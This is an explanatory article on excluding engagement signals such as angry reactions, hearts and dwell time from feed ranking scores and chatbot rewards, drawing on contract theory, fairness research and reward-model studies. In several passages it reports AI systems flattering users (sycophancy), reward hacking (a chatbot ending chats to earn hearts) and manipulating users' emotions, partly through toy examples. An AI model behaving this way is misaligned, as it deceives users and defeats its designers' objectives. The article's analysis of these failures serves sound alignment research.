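# Which signals should be left out of an AI system's training objective

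## What it means to leave a signal out

Recommender systems choose and order what people see on a social network, video site or online shop. Chatbots write replies to what users type. Both learn from their users, whose likes, comments, angry emojis, pauses over a photograph and abandoned conversations all leave records. A signal is any such record that a developer could use to train or steer the system. The developer builds a training objective, the quantity the system has to maximise, from some of these signals. The objective is a ranking score in a feed and a reward in a chatbot.

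Most of the available signals are forms of engagement, which are actions users take on an item or a reply, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Engagement is plentiful because users produce it without being asked. It can differ from stated preference, which is what people say they want or value when asked. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 remark by Mark Zuckerberg that people engage more with posts close to the edge of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

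An exclusion is a developer's deliberate choice not to use a signal because they think it rewards the wrong thing. Facebook's angry reaction is a well-known case. From 2017 the company counted each emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. It later cut the angry reaction's value to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

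Dwell time, the time a user spends on an item whether or not they click or react, raises a similar worry about compulsion. When Twitter released its ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that dwell time seemed to be missing and described the omission as good, because people slow down for trashy posts they would never share.

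A user may press thumbs-up because a reply was correct or because it was flattering, and the log records the same click either way. A chatbot that learns from such clicks can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that the company began to withdraw after three days because it was sycophantic.

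### How a feed scores a post

Ranking starts with predictions. For each post that might go into a user's feed, a model estimates the chance that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each estimate by a number, the weight, and adds up the results, and the post with the highest total goes on top. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reproduce the version in leaked TikTok documents:

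score = P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E(playtime) × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, E(playtime) is the predicted viewing time, and each w is a weight. The model learns the predictions from data, but people usually set the weights. Milli and colleagues write that employees choose them using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version and the rest keep the old one. Platforms often want to know which weights keep users coming back longest, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to work that out.

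Suppose a feed has room at the top for one of two posts. Its owner gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 4. With invented but plausible predictions for one user, the sum looks like this:

| | Weight | Post A: a friend's hiking photos | Post B: a story about a council scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a comment | 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 5, then 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
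| Score with anger at 5 | | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Score with anger at 0 | | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With the angry reaction weighted at 5, post A (the photos) scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.03 × 4 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.33. Post B (the scandal) scores 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.47, more than half of it from anger, so it ranks first. With the weight at 0 and the same user, posts and predictions, post A ranks first by 0.32 to 0.22. Any weight below about 2.1 puts post A first, so a cut from 5 to 2 would also have reordered the posts.

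Post B keeps the 0.16 points it earns from comments, and some people comment because they are angry. To that extent, a comment is a proxy for the angry reaction, which means it stands in for that reaction because the two tend to occur together. Proxy recovery is the return of an excluded signal's influence through other signals that correlate with it.

Real feeds use the same kind of sum with more terms. X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code in August 2026 and this time included the weights, as Slashdot reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. Social Media Today lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −31 for a block and −234 for a report.

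These weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim that spread because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. If the model puts a viewer's chance of reporting a post at 1 in 10,000, the post loses 0.0234 points, while a 5 per cent chance of a like adds 0.025. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably because their probabilities are so small.

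One zero in X's list could also make it look as if X had excluded dwell time, when it hasn't. The model predicts whether the viewer will dwell on a post, and X gives that yes-or-no prediction a weight of 0.0. But the model separately predicts how many seconds the viewer will stay, and each second has a weight of 0.004. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that, going by the weights alone, 125 seconds of dwell add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

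### How a chatbot's replies get a score

A chatbot has no list of posts to sort, so its developers score the replies it writes. They show annotators pairs of replies to the same message and record which one each annotator prefers. From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to predict human approval. It gives every reply a number r. In the standard form, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use for Meta's social chatbots, the predicted chance that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

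1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that an annotator will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73 per cent. Once the reward model predicts the annotators' choices reasonably well, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

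A training objective can include users' own reactions alongside annotators' choices. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for Meta's assistant that predicts whether a user will put a heart emoji on a reply, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness at a weight of 0.7 and for safety at 0.3, and trained three versions of the chatbot with the heart at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each aim counted in training overall, not how scores were added up for each reply. The version at 0 leaves the heart out in the same sense as a zero weight on the angry reaction does. A heavy weight brings a risk of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective by means its designers did not want.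 For instance, a chatbot might start saying goodbye in mid-conversation because warm goodbyes collect hearts.

Removing a signal changes a feed sooner than it changes a chatbot. A feed applies its weights whenever it ranks posts, so a new weight takes effect almost at once. A reward changes the chatbot's parameters during training, so deleting the heart term from the reward afterwards has no effect until the developers retrain the model or go back to an older one.

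### Where a signal can enter

A weight in the objective is only one of the places where a signal can act. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, point out that "the platform maximises clicks" can mean four different things, and they arrange these in a hierarchy:

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see rule-breaking content |
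| Holdback objective | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months did any good | Differences in daily users, views or quality against a holdout |
| Launch objective | Whether a new feature goes live, usually after 1 to 2 weeks of testing | Differences in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function objective | Which item ranks above which | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A holdout is a random group of users whom the platform keeps on an old or reduced version for months to measure long-run effects. The ranking score and the chatbot's reward both belong in the bottom row.

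The hierarchy covers objectives, but a signal can also enter the system as an input to a prediction. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), a paper on recommenders that predict a user's next step from the sequence of earlier ones, writes the scoring task as p(action | item, history), the probability of an action given the item on offer and what the user did before. An angry reaction can be the action, which the system predicts and can rank on, or part of the history, where it helps predict something else, such as a comment. Setting its weight to zero stops only the first use. This matters for feeds like X's, whose documentation, as quoted in heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, describes a model that works out relevance from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. A like that adds very little to a post's final score may still affect the other predictions considerably.

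The remaining way a signal can enter training is through the choice of data, even when the reward leaves it out, as with the Meta chatbots that Nie and colleagues describe. The team built predictors for five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They ended up using two, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to select examples. A model wrote several replies to a real user's message, and the pipeline kept the best-scoring reply if it cleared a threshold. The chatbot later trained on these replies. In the reinforcement stage that followed, the reward came from the model of annotators' preferences.

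Meta was still optimising for engagement, although user behaviour seems absent from that last reward. The annotators had ranked replies by how engaging they found them. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version of the chatbot, typically with a tenth of the traffic in each arm, and measured how regularly users engaged and how much they did when they engaged. The declared goal of the whole project was to raise those two figures. The team dropped the other reactions because reaction data are noisy and the two it kept gave the most reliable results, not out of concern for users.

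Launch tests can bring back a signal that was left out of the reward. Han and colleagues recommend running the heart predictor on a new model before release, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety, and holding back any model that would earn fewer hearts. If a developer trains ten chatbots with the heart's weight set to zero, then releases whichever one the predictor rates highest, hearts still affect which model users get. The pressure is weaker than in training, where Han and colleagues ran some 10,000 steps of adjustment, but it builds up if every release has to pass the same test. Interconnects lists engagement time and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the things OpenAI compares on a small set of users before it releases a model.

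### What the evidence has to settle

Whether leaving out a signal is justified depends on what information it carries. An angry reaction shows that the user noticed the post and cared about it. The mistake is to read it as a request for more. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users in which the feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. This is a reason to distrust engagement as a measure of interest, but it doesn't show which of X's sixty predictions to drop.

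Even when leaving a signal out is justified, it may still influence the system through comments, past behaviour or launch tests. Setting its weight to zero in the configuration file therefore doesn't show that its influence is gone. Checking this requires comparing what users see, or what the chatbot writes, with and without the signal.

Leaving signals out also has drawbacks. In an extreme case, Facebook and Instagram ran experiments in 2020 with feeds ordered mostly by time, and over three months the time people spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Those feeds dropped much more than one signal, so dropping a single one should have a smaller effect. The measured effect also depends on how long the experiment runs. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of its quality terms, the scores that push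 down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. A two-week launch test would probably have shown only that the quality terms reduced activity.

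## When theory favours ignoring an informative signal

Economists have studied a version of this question in employment contracts. An employer wants a worker to put in effort but cannot observe it. She sees only the results, which depend partly on luck, and perhaps another signal, such as a supervisor's impression. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, concluded that this signal should affect the worker's pay whenever it adds any information about what the worker did. That conclusion counts against leaving out an informative signal.

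### The case for using everything

Economists call that answer the informativeness principle. Let x be the result, a the worker's action and y the extra clue. The clue is worthless only if the joint probability of x and y has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

When an agent's action a affects a signal y only through the outcome x, someone who already knows x learns nothing more about a from y. Holmström proved that in all other cases, some contract that uses y leaves both sides better off than the best contract without it. One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more when he wasn't responsible for that part.

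Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a case where a signal should be ignored. Suppose better locks make a burglary less likely but don't change how much a burglar takes. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss is no further evidence about the locks, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay for everything above it.

Even a very noisy signal is worth using if it is informative, because the employer can make pay respond to it so slightly that the better incentive outweighs the added uncertainty in the worker's income. But the proof assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use.

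Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) later narrowed the principle a little in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*. They consider a manager who might shirk or might spend the firm's money on a hopeless project that interests him. His hours in the office help the owner detect shirking. But if the project is the main temptation, his hours don't help her, because he will come in every day to work on it. A signal that distinguishes the action she wants from every alternative is valuable except in rare coincidences.

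Holmström himself added the restriction that matters more for feeds. If the employer can use only simple contracts, such as pay that rises in a straight line with each measure, an informative signal may not improve them. The restriction is relevant to feeds because a feed's score is also a straight-line formula.

### The best weights for a feed

Milli and colleagues worked out what the weights in such a formula should be. In their model, two producers each offer a post to one user, who would on reflection value one more than the other. The best weights give the better post the highest chance of ranking first.

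Two properties of a signal decide its weight. Value-faithfulness (VF) is the gap between how likely the user is to produce the signal on the better post and on the worse one. Variance measures how much the system's prediction of the signal would change if it learned from a different sample of data. The theorem is

w* ∝ Σ⁻¹ VF

where Σ is a table of the variances. When the errors in the predictions are independent, each signal's weight is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance.

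Suppose a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1, and a click has a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.2. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives 6 for the like and 0.5 for the click. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08. The click is a poor signal on both measures but still gets some weight. Its weight would be zero only if people clicked equally often on good and bad posts, or if the predictions were infinitely noisy.

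When a signal appears more often on the worse of two posts, Milli and colleagues count its absence in a post's favour, which amounts to giving the signal a negative weight rather than zero. If angry reactions mark posts that people regret seeing, leaving them out of a feed's ranking wastes information.

How much it wastes depends on the numbers. In the model, the chance that the better post ranks first is Φ(w·VF / √(2wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the like and the click this gives:

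| Weight on like | Weight on click | Chance that the better post ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 56.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 81.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 0.083 (the best) | 91.2% |

Dropping the click loses about 0.15 percentage points, while giving it the same weight as the like loses almost ten. Any click weight above roughly 0.17, about twice the best value, does worse than a weight of zero. A team that can't estimate the right weight to within a factor of two is therefore safer leaving a weak signal out, even though a team that knew the right weight would keep it. Facebook's first setting, which counted a heart and an angry face as five likes each, was not a careful estimate of either.

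The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that prediction errors are independent. In the example, a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors for likes and clicks would reduce the click's best weight to zero. Another assumption is that the posts a user values all attract similar engagement. When Milli and colleagues simulated valued posts that differed from one another, the theorem's weights were no longer the best.

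In the model, the two producers can put effort into raising a signal without improving their posts, for instance by writing a clickbait title. Gaming is equally hard and equally rewarding for both, so they put in the same effort and the ranking doesn't change. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easily a signal can be gamed. Producers, however, would be better off if the feed rewarded behaviour that is hard to fake. Milli and colleagues note that the result for users would fail if producers' effort improved the posts. It should also fail if the effort made them worse, which is the usual complaint about clickbait.

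Above all, the theorem considers only value to the user. If someone enjoys a slanderous post and would still say so on reflection, showing it counts as a success under the theorem, whatever happens to the person it slanders. Misinformation fell when Milli and colleagues re-ranked widely viewed Facebook links from 2017 with weights of this kind, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### When a reward draws effort from other work

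Sometimes an accurate signal should be left out of the reward. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills reasonably well but don't measure curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who earns a bonus for test results has a reason to neglect both.

In the model the teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (task 1) and into higher-order thinking (task 2). The school sees a noisy score for task 1 and nothing for task 2. It pays a fixed salary plus α for each point of the score. The best α is

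α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes the other more burdensome. σ² is the noise in the score, and r is the teacher's aversion to an uncertain income.

Take B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1.2, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ² = 0.5, and let only C₁₂ change:

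| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1.16 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.67 |
| Compete somewhat | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Compete strongly | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Compete very strongly | 0.9 | −0.07 |

In the fourth row, each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes 0.8 units away from higher-order thinking. The school gains 1 and loses 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the net gain is only 0.04. A better test wouldn't help, because the best α is only 0.04 even with no noise.

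In the last row, the school would do best to charge teachers for good scores. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this is pointless if teachers can freely lower the scores, and the best reward may then be exactly zero. They also find that the best bonus for speed is exactly zero for a builder renovating a house, when the owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and the job is worthless without any care. A bonus would lead him to put all his time into speed, but with a flat fee he doesn't mind how he divides his hours and will do as the owner asks.

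This doesn't contradict the informativeness principle, because that principle comes from a model in which the worker chooses only one kind of effort. The test score is good evidence about one part of the teacher's job, and the problem comes from paying for that part alone.

Holmström's lecture also covers the case where the agent can raise the measure by doing something useless. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers to sell more products to each customer, and some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Suppose honest work and manipulation raise the measure equally and cost the agent the same, and the cost of each rises as the square of the effort put into it. The best reward for raising the measure is then half what it would be without manipulation. If each unit of manipulation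 also does as much harm as a unit of honest work does good, the best reward is zero.

A feed's creators fit these models well. They have limited time, the feed rewards them with reach, and making provocative posts takes time away from reporting. Holmström's two ways to protect the neglected task are to reward it directly, however poor the measure, or to weaken the reward for the competing task. For a feed, that could mean adding a survey-based quality score or reducing the weight on comments.

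The comparison with a trained chatbot is looser, although several researchers have drawn it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with the idea of treating a reward model as a contract. But a chatbot has no income at risk, so the formula's risk term has no counterpart. It also has no fixed working time to divide between tasks. Accuracy and approval compete only where a single reply can't achieve both, as when a user is wrong and doesn't want to be corrected. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) represents such conflicts as limits on which combinations of qualities an output can have. A clear answer to a factual question may involve no conflict, and a thumbs-up is then reasonable to reward.

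Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people like a certain amount of work, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches children to think. A chatbot with no reward for accuracy behaves as its earlier training left it, which may or may not make it accurate. The best rewards also depend on the training method. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* includes a term that keeps the model's choices spread over many replies, so its best rewards differ from those in earlier contract models.

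Developers have one advantage over employers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* stresses that the structure of an AI system's performance measure is unusually transparent. A team can train the same chatbot with several different weights on thumbs-up ratings and check whether accuracy drops, whereas a school would have trouble running that test on its teachers.

### Cutting the path through the user's feelings

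Neither model covers a system that changes the user. A feed can get comments by showing a user posts he already wants to discuss, or by making him angry enough to comment on anything. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that rewards only comments gained in the first way.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if a designer can't readily write down a reward for it, perhaps because its possible values have no ethical ranking or because the law forbids rewarding it. It is manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and emotions seem to qualify too.

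The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. A simple one for a feed has these two paths:

post shown → user's interest in the topic → comments → reward

post shown → user's anger → comments → reward

A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the system's action through that thing to its reward. The second path gives the feed an incentive to control the user's anger, and setting the angry reaction's weight to zero leaves that incentive in place because the reaction isn't on the path. Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that leaving the delicate state out of the reward isn't enough to remove the incentive to control it, because the state may affect other things that are in the reward.

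Their solution is to change how the system evaluates an action. The designer picks a default action, such as showing a random post. The system then works out the reward it would get from action a if the delicate state developed as it would have under the default:

objective(a) = reward(a, Z under the default action)

where Z is the delicate state. Suppose a calm post leads to 3 comments over a session. An enraging post leads to 5, but would lead to only 2 if the user stayed as calm as he would have been under the default. An ordinary objective picks the enraging post, by 5 to 3. The path-specific objective picks the calm one, by 3 to 2. (These numbers are invented.)

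The system can still respond to a user who is already angry for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a toy world in which an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 but a person blocks it, and the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, but it takes the short one if the person has already fallen in.

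They also tested the objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. They treated the users' preferences as delicate. The new objective slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

People's tastes still drifted, though, even when recommendations were random, because seeing a topic was enough to increase interest in it. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence without any such incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where it might not be stable, in which the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that radicalise him. For such reasons, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable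 Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, which includes effects that the narrower definition would class as accidental.

The objective is also hard to measure. In the invented example, the figure of 2 comments is for a user who sees the enraging post but has the mood that goes with a different one. For a single step, a researcher might estimate it from people who saw the post and stayed calm. This doesn't work over a longer session, because the user's first reply affects his later comments both directly, by starting a conversation, and indirectly, by changing his mood. For the direct effect, the objective uses the reply he wrote after the enraging post, but for the effect through mood, it uses the reply he would have written after the default post. Nobody can observe both replies in the same person, and Farquhar and colleagues report that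 no experiment can identify effects like this beyond one time step.

Developers would have to use a simulation or a rough substitute, such as scoring every post as though the user's mood had not changed since he opened the app. Even that requires a way to observe moods and a causal diagram that leaves out nothing important.

*MONA* (2025) applies the same test for incentives to a training method that is easier to use. The method scores each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so the system has no incentive to control later states. It still has an incentive to control the approval. If approval meant a user's thumbs-up, the system would have an incentive to flatter the user.

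### Six reasons for an exclusion

These theories give a developer several reasons to leave out a signal. Each reason needs its own evidence, and few directly imply that the signal's weight should be zero.

| Reason | What the developer has to show | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The signal is no more common on items that users say they value than on items they don't | Zero weight, or a negative one if it is less common |
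| Noisy | Predictions of the signal change a lot when the team retrains on different samples | A small weight, or zero if nobody can set a small one accurately |
| Easy to game | Creators, or the chatbot itself, can raise the signal without doing anything useful, and do so at the expense of quality | A lower weight, down to zero if the gaming does enough harm |
| Harmful to third parties | Rewarding the signal hurts people other than the user | A lower or negative weight, even if users are happy |
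| Manipulative | The system earns more reward by changing what users feel or believe | An objective that gives no credit for that path |
| Lacking consent | Users never agreed to this use of the signal, or refuse when asked | Removal from the inputs and training data as well as the score |

The first two are the easiest to check. Milli and colleagues suggest asking users whether they valued particular items, then comparing how often the signal appears on the valued items and on the others. If angry reactions appeared on 2 per cent of valued posts and 5 per cent of the rest, the gap would be −3 percentage points, and a feed that served only its users would count angry reactions against a post. To measure noise, a team can train the predictor on many resampled versions of its data and measure how much the predictions vary.

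Gaming is harder to measure because creators take time to adapt. Milli and colleagues recommend talking to creators. They cite YouTube, which switched from counting views to counting watch time and then warned creators that their old tricks might backfire. An ordinary A/B test measures gaming poorly because it changes what only some users see, and a creator's audience usually includes people in both groups.

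A survey of satisfied users doesn't show whether third parties are harmed. To find out, the developer has to look at the people the posts are about, or at the wider effects of what spreads. A correlation between anger and comments isn't enough to establish manipulation, since people also comment angrily when their anger is justified. The developer has to show that the system causes the anger and gains from causing it.

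Lack of consent can be a reason to leave out a signal even if it is accurate, hard to game and harmless. Someone might accept a shop recording their purchases but object to a chatbot learning from how lonely they sound. Giving the signal zero weight in the objective doesn't meet that objection if the system still uses the signal to predict other behaviour.

Developers may also hold back a perfectly good signal so that they can use it as an independent check on the finished system.

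Emotions are awkward signals to leave out, because a critic can fairly object that a company that ignores anger is judging what its users may feel. In the earlier worked example, the post that fell when anger lost its weight was about a council scandal, and its readers may have had good reason to be furious. Ignoring their anger makes it harder for the story to reach other people.

Users can still be angry and say so, which partly answers the objection. The company decides only whether their anger gets the post shown to more people, and it was already deciding that when the weight was five. But the objection has force when a company ignores one emotion and keeps another. Farquhar and colleagues accept that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Their method lets designers avoid ranking emotions only if it treats them all alike, and a feed can exploit affection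 as easily as anger. A company that ignores angry faces and rewards hearts therefore can't justify the difference by citing manipulation alone. It could argue that anger does more harm to other people, or that users regret the posts that make them angry. To support the second claim, it would have to ask users, which would also leave some of the judgement to them.

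## Why a zero weight does not remove a signal's influence

Suppose a company sets the weight of angry reactions to zero because it has decided they shouldn't count. Those reactions still influence the system to the extent that the remaining signals correlate with anger.

Call the excluded signal A (predicted angry reactions, say) and a kept signal B (predicted comments). Scale both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that they correlate r = 0.8 across the posts that could go into a user's feed. With equal weights the score is A + B. Its covariance with A is 1 + r = 1.8 and its variance is 2 + 2r = 3.6, so its correlation with A is

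(1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = 1.8 / 1.90 = 0.95

When A's weight is zero, the score is B alone, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with A. If both signals are normally distributed, the top tenth of posts by score averaged 1.67 standard deviations above the mean on A before the change and average 1.40 after it, a drop of about a sixth. Removing A works much better when the correlation between the signals is low. At r = 0.2, it reduces the score's correlation with A from 0.77 to 0.2.

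But a feed keeps many signals, and weak correlations add up. Take five kept signals that each correlate 0.5 with A and have nothing else in common. Each consists of 0.5 × A plus noise of its own, so any two of them correlate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their sum has a covariance of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 with A and a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.25 = 10, which gives a correlation of 2.5 / √10 = 0.79. The noise partly cancels out in the sum, while the part that comes from A doesn't. For n such signals the correlation is

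nr / √(n + n(n − 1)r²)

The sum of sixty signals would have a correlation of 0.85 with A even if each signal's correlation were only 0.2. Real signals also share other causes, such as an eye-catching picture, which usually lowers the sum's correlation with A. If the five signals were copies of one another, their sum's correlation with A would stay at 0.5.

### The weight that cancels a signal

The covariance of B + wA with A is r + w, so the company has to give A a weight of −r to make the score uncorrelated with A. That weight is −0.8 here and would be −2.5 for the sum of the five signals.

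| Weight on A (B has weight 1) | Score's correlation with A | Score's correlation with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| −0.4 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| −1 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

At the fully neutral weight, the score follows comments only loosely. A weight of −0.4, halfway to neutral, weakens that link only slightly and removes more of A's influence than the cut from 1 to 0 did. In a real feed the signals have different spreads. If predicted comments vary three times as much from post to post as predicted angry reactions do, the neutral weight is −2.4 for each unit of weight on comments.

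A neutral score therefore requires the company to keep collecting and predicting the signal it meant to ignore. This is a serious obstacle if the company excluded the signal because users had not agreed to its use.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) derives a formula of the same shape, with a score proportional to X − βP, where X is a kept feature and P is the unwanted signal. However, β there is the effect of P on X, which may be smaller than their correlation. For example, an important story can make people both angry and talkative. Suppose that A measures anger perfectly, that 0.5 of the 0.8 correlation comes from anger making people comment, and that the other 0.3 comes from the story's importance. A weight of −0.5 cancels the effect of anger but leaves a correlation of 0.45 between the score and anger. A weight of −0.8 removes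 the correlation but also lowers the story's score for being important. Choosing between these weights requires an estimate of cause and effect, which a table of correlations can't supply and which Kilbertus and colleagues say is hard to obtain.

They also prove that leaving a signal out is enough if it has no causal effect on any feature that the system keeps. Clicking the angry emoji probably does little to make someone comment, so a company that wanted to ignore only the click could just give it a zero weight. But a company usually wants to ignore the anger, which leads to both the click and the comment.

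### Fairness through unawareness

Lenders and employers run into the same problem when the law forbids them to decide by race or sex. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) explained in *Fairness Through Awareness* that deleting those columns from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails because other data encode the deleted attribute redundantly. After months or years of online activity, they wrote, membership of a group may be "embedded holographically" in a person's history. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting the entry from his own Facebook profile would almost surely not hide it. They also considered letting users choose which attributes an online service should ignore, but the user and the company might both be unaware of what else encodes those attributes.

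*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records for predicting income, and retrained several algorithms. Their accuracy and the disparity between men and women hardly changed. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed both the sensitive features and the features that correlated strongly with them. The classifiers became less accurate and still discriminated to some degree, because non-linear proxies remained.

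A non-linear proxy can have almost no correlation with the attribute it reveals. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, generated 10,000 artificial records in which a fifth of the people belonged to a group, and concentrated the members in one range of a feature. In the strongest version, members made up 91 per cent of the most revealing tenth of the records, yet the feature's correlation with membership was 0.02. The models that supply a feed's predictions can often single out a range in the middle of a feature, which a weighted sum can't do. A table of correlations may therefore understate what the kept signals reveal about A.

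The problem is harder for feeds than for lenders in one respect, because a feed can make its users angrier, while a lender's model doesn't change anyone's race or sex.

### Passive and active recovery

In the calculations above, the kept signals carried some of A's influence only because they were already correlated with A. This is passive recovery, and a team can estimate it from its logs before changing anything. In active recovery, an optimised system or the people who produce content make more use of whatever channel is left, so the correlation grows after the exclusion. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes a related distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use, roughly whether a feature could stand in for an attribute and whether a model relies on it to do so.

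The mildest active recovery happens when a team refits its weights. Suppose that a user's visits next week rise equally with A, B and a third signal C, which is unrelated to the other two, and that the team chooses the weights that best predict visits:

| | Weights on A, B, C | Score's correlation with A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exclusion | 1, 1, 1 | 0.84 |
| A set to zero, the rest unchanged | 0, 1, 1 | 0.57 |
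| Weights refitted without A | 0, 1.8, 1 | 0.70 |

B's weight rises by 0.8 because B now also predicts the visits that A used to predict. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes detecting it by refitting the model with the missing variable and checking whether the model relies less on the suspected proxy. In the example, B's weight falls back from 1.8 to 1, so 0.8 of it was due to leaving out A. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, argues for keeping a sensitive attribute in the data during training but out of the final model. Here that would mean fitting all three weights and then dropping A. This would prevent the active part of the recovery but not the passive part, and the correlation would stay at 0.57.

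A chatbot has more room for active recovery than a feed, because it writes the replies that the reward model scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light training on a reward changes how often a behaviour occurs by approximately

β × Cov(behaviour, reward)

where β is the strength of the training and the covariance is taken over the replies that the untrained model would give. The reward needs no term for the behaviour. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake in 30 per cent of its replies, and the reward model gives every agreeing reply one point more than every correcting one. Their exact formula then puts agreement at 54 per cent for β = 1 and 76 per cent for β = 2.

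Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of N replies produced more agreement on those questions as N grew, but less on the others. Stronger optimisation can therefore also reduce an unwanted behaviour when the rest of the reward counts against it.

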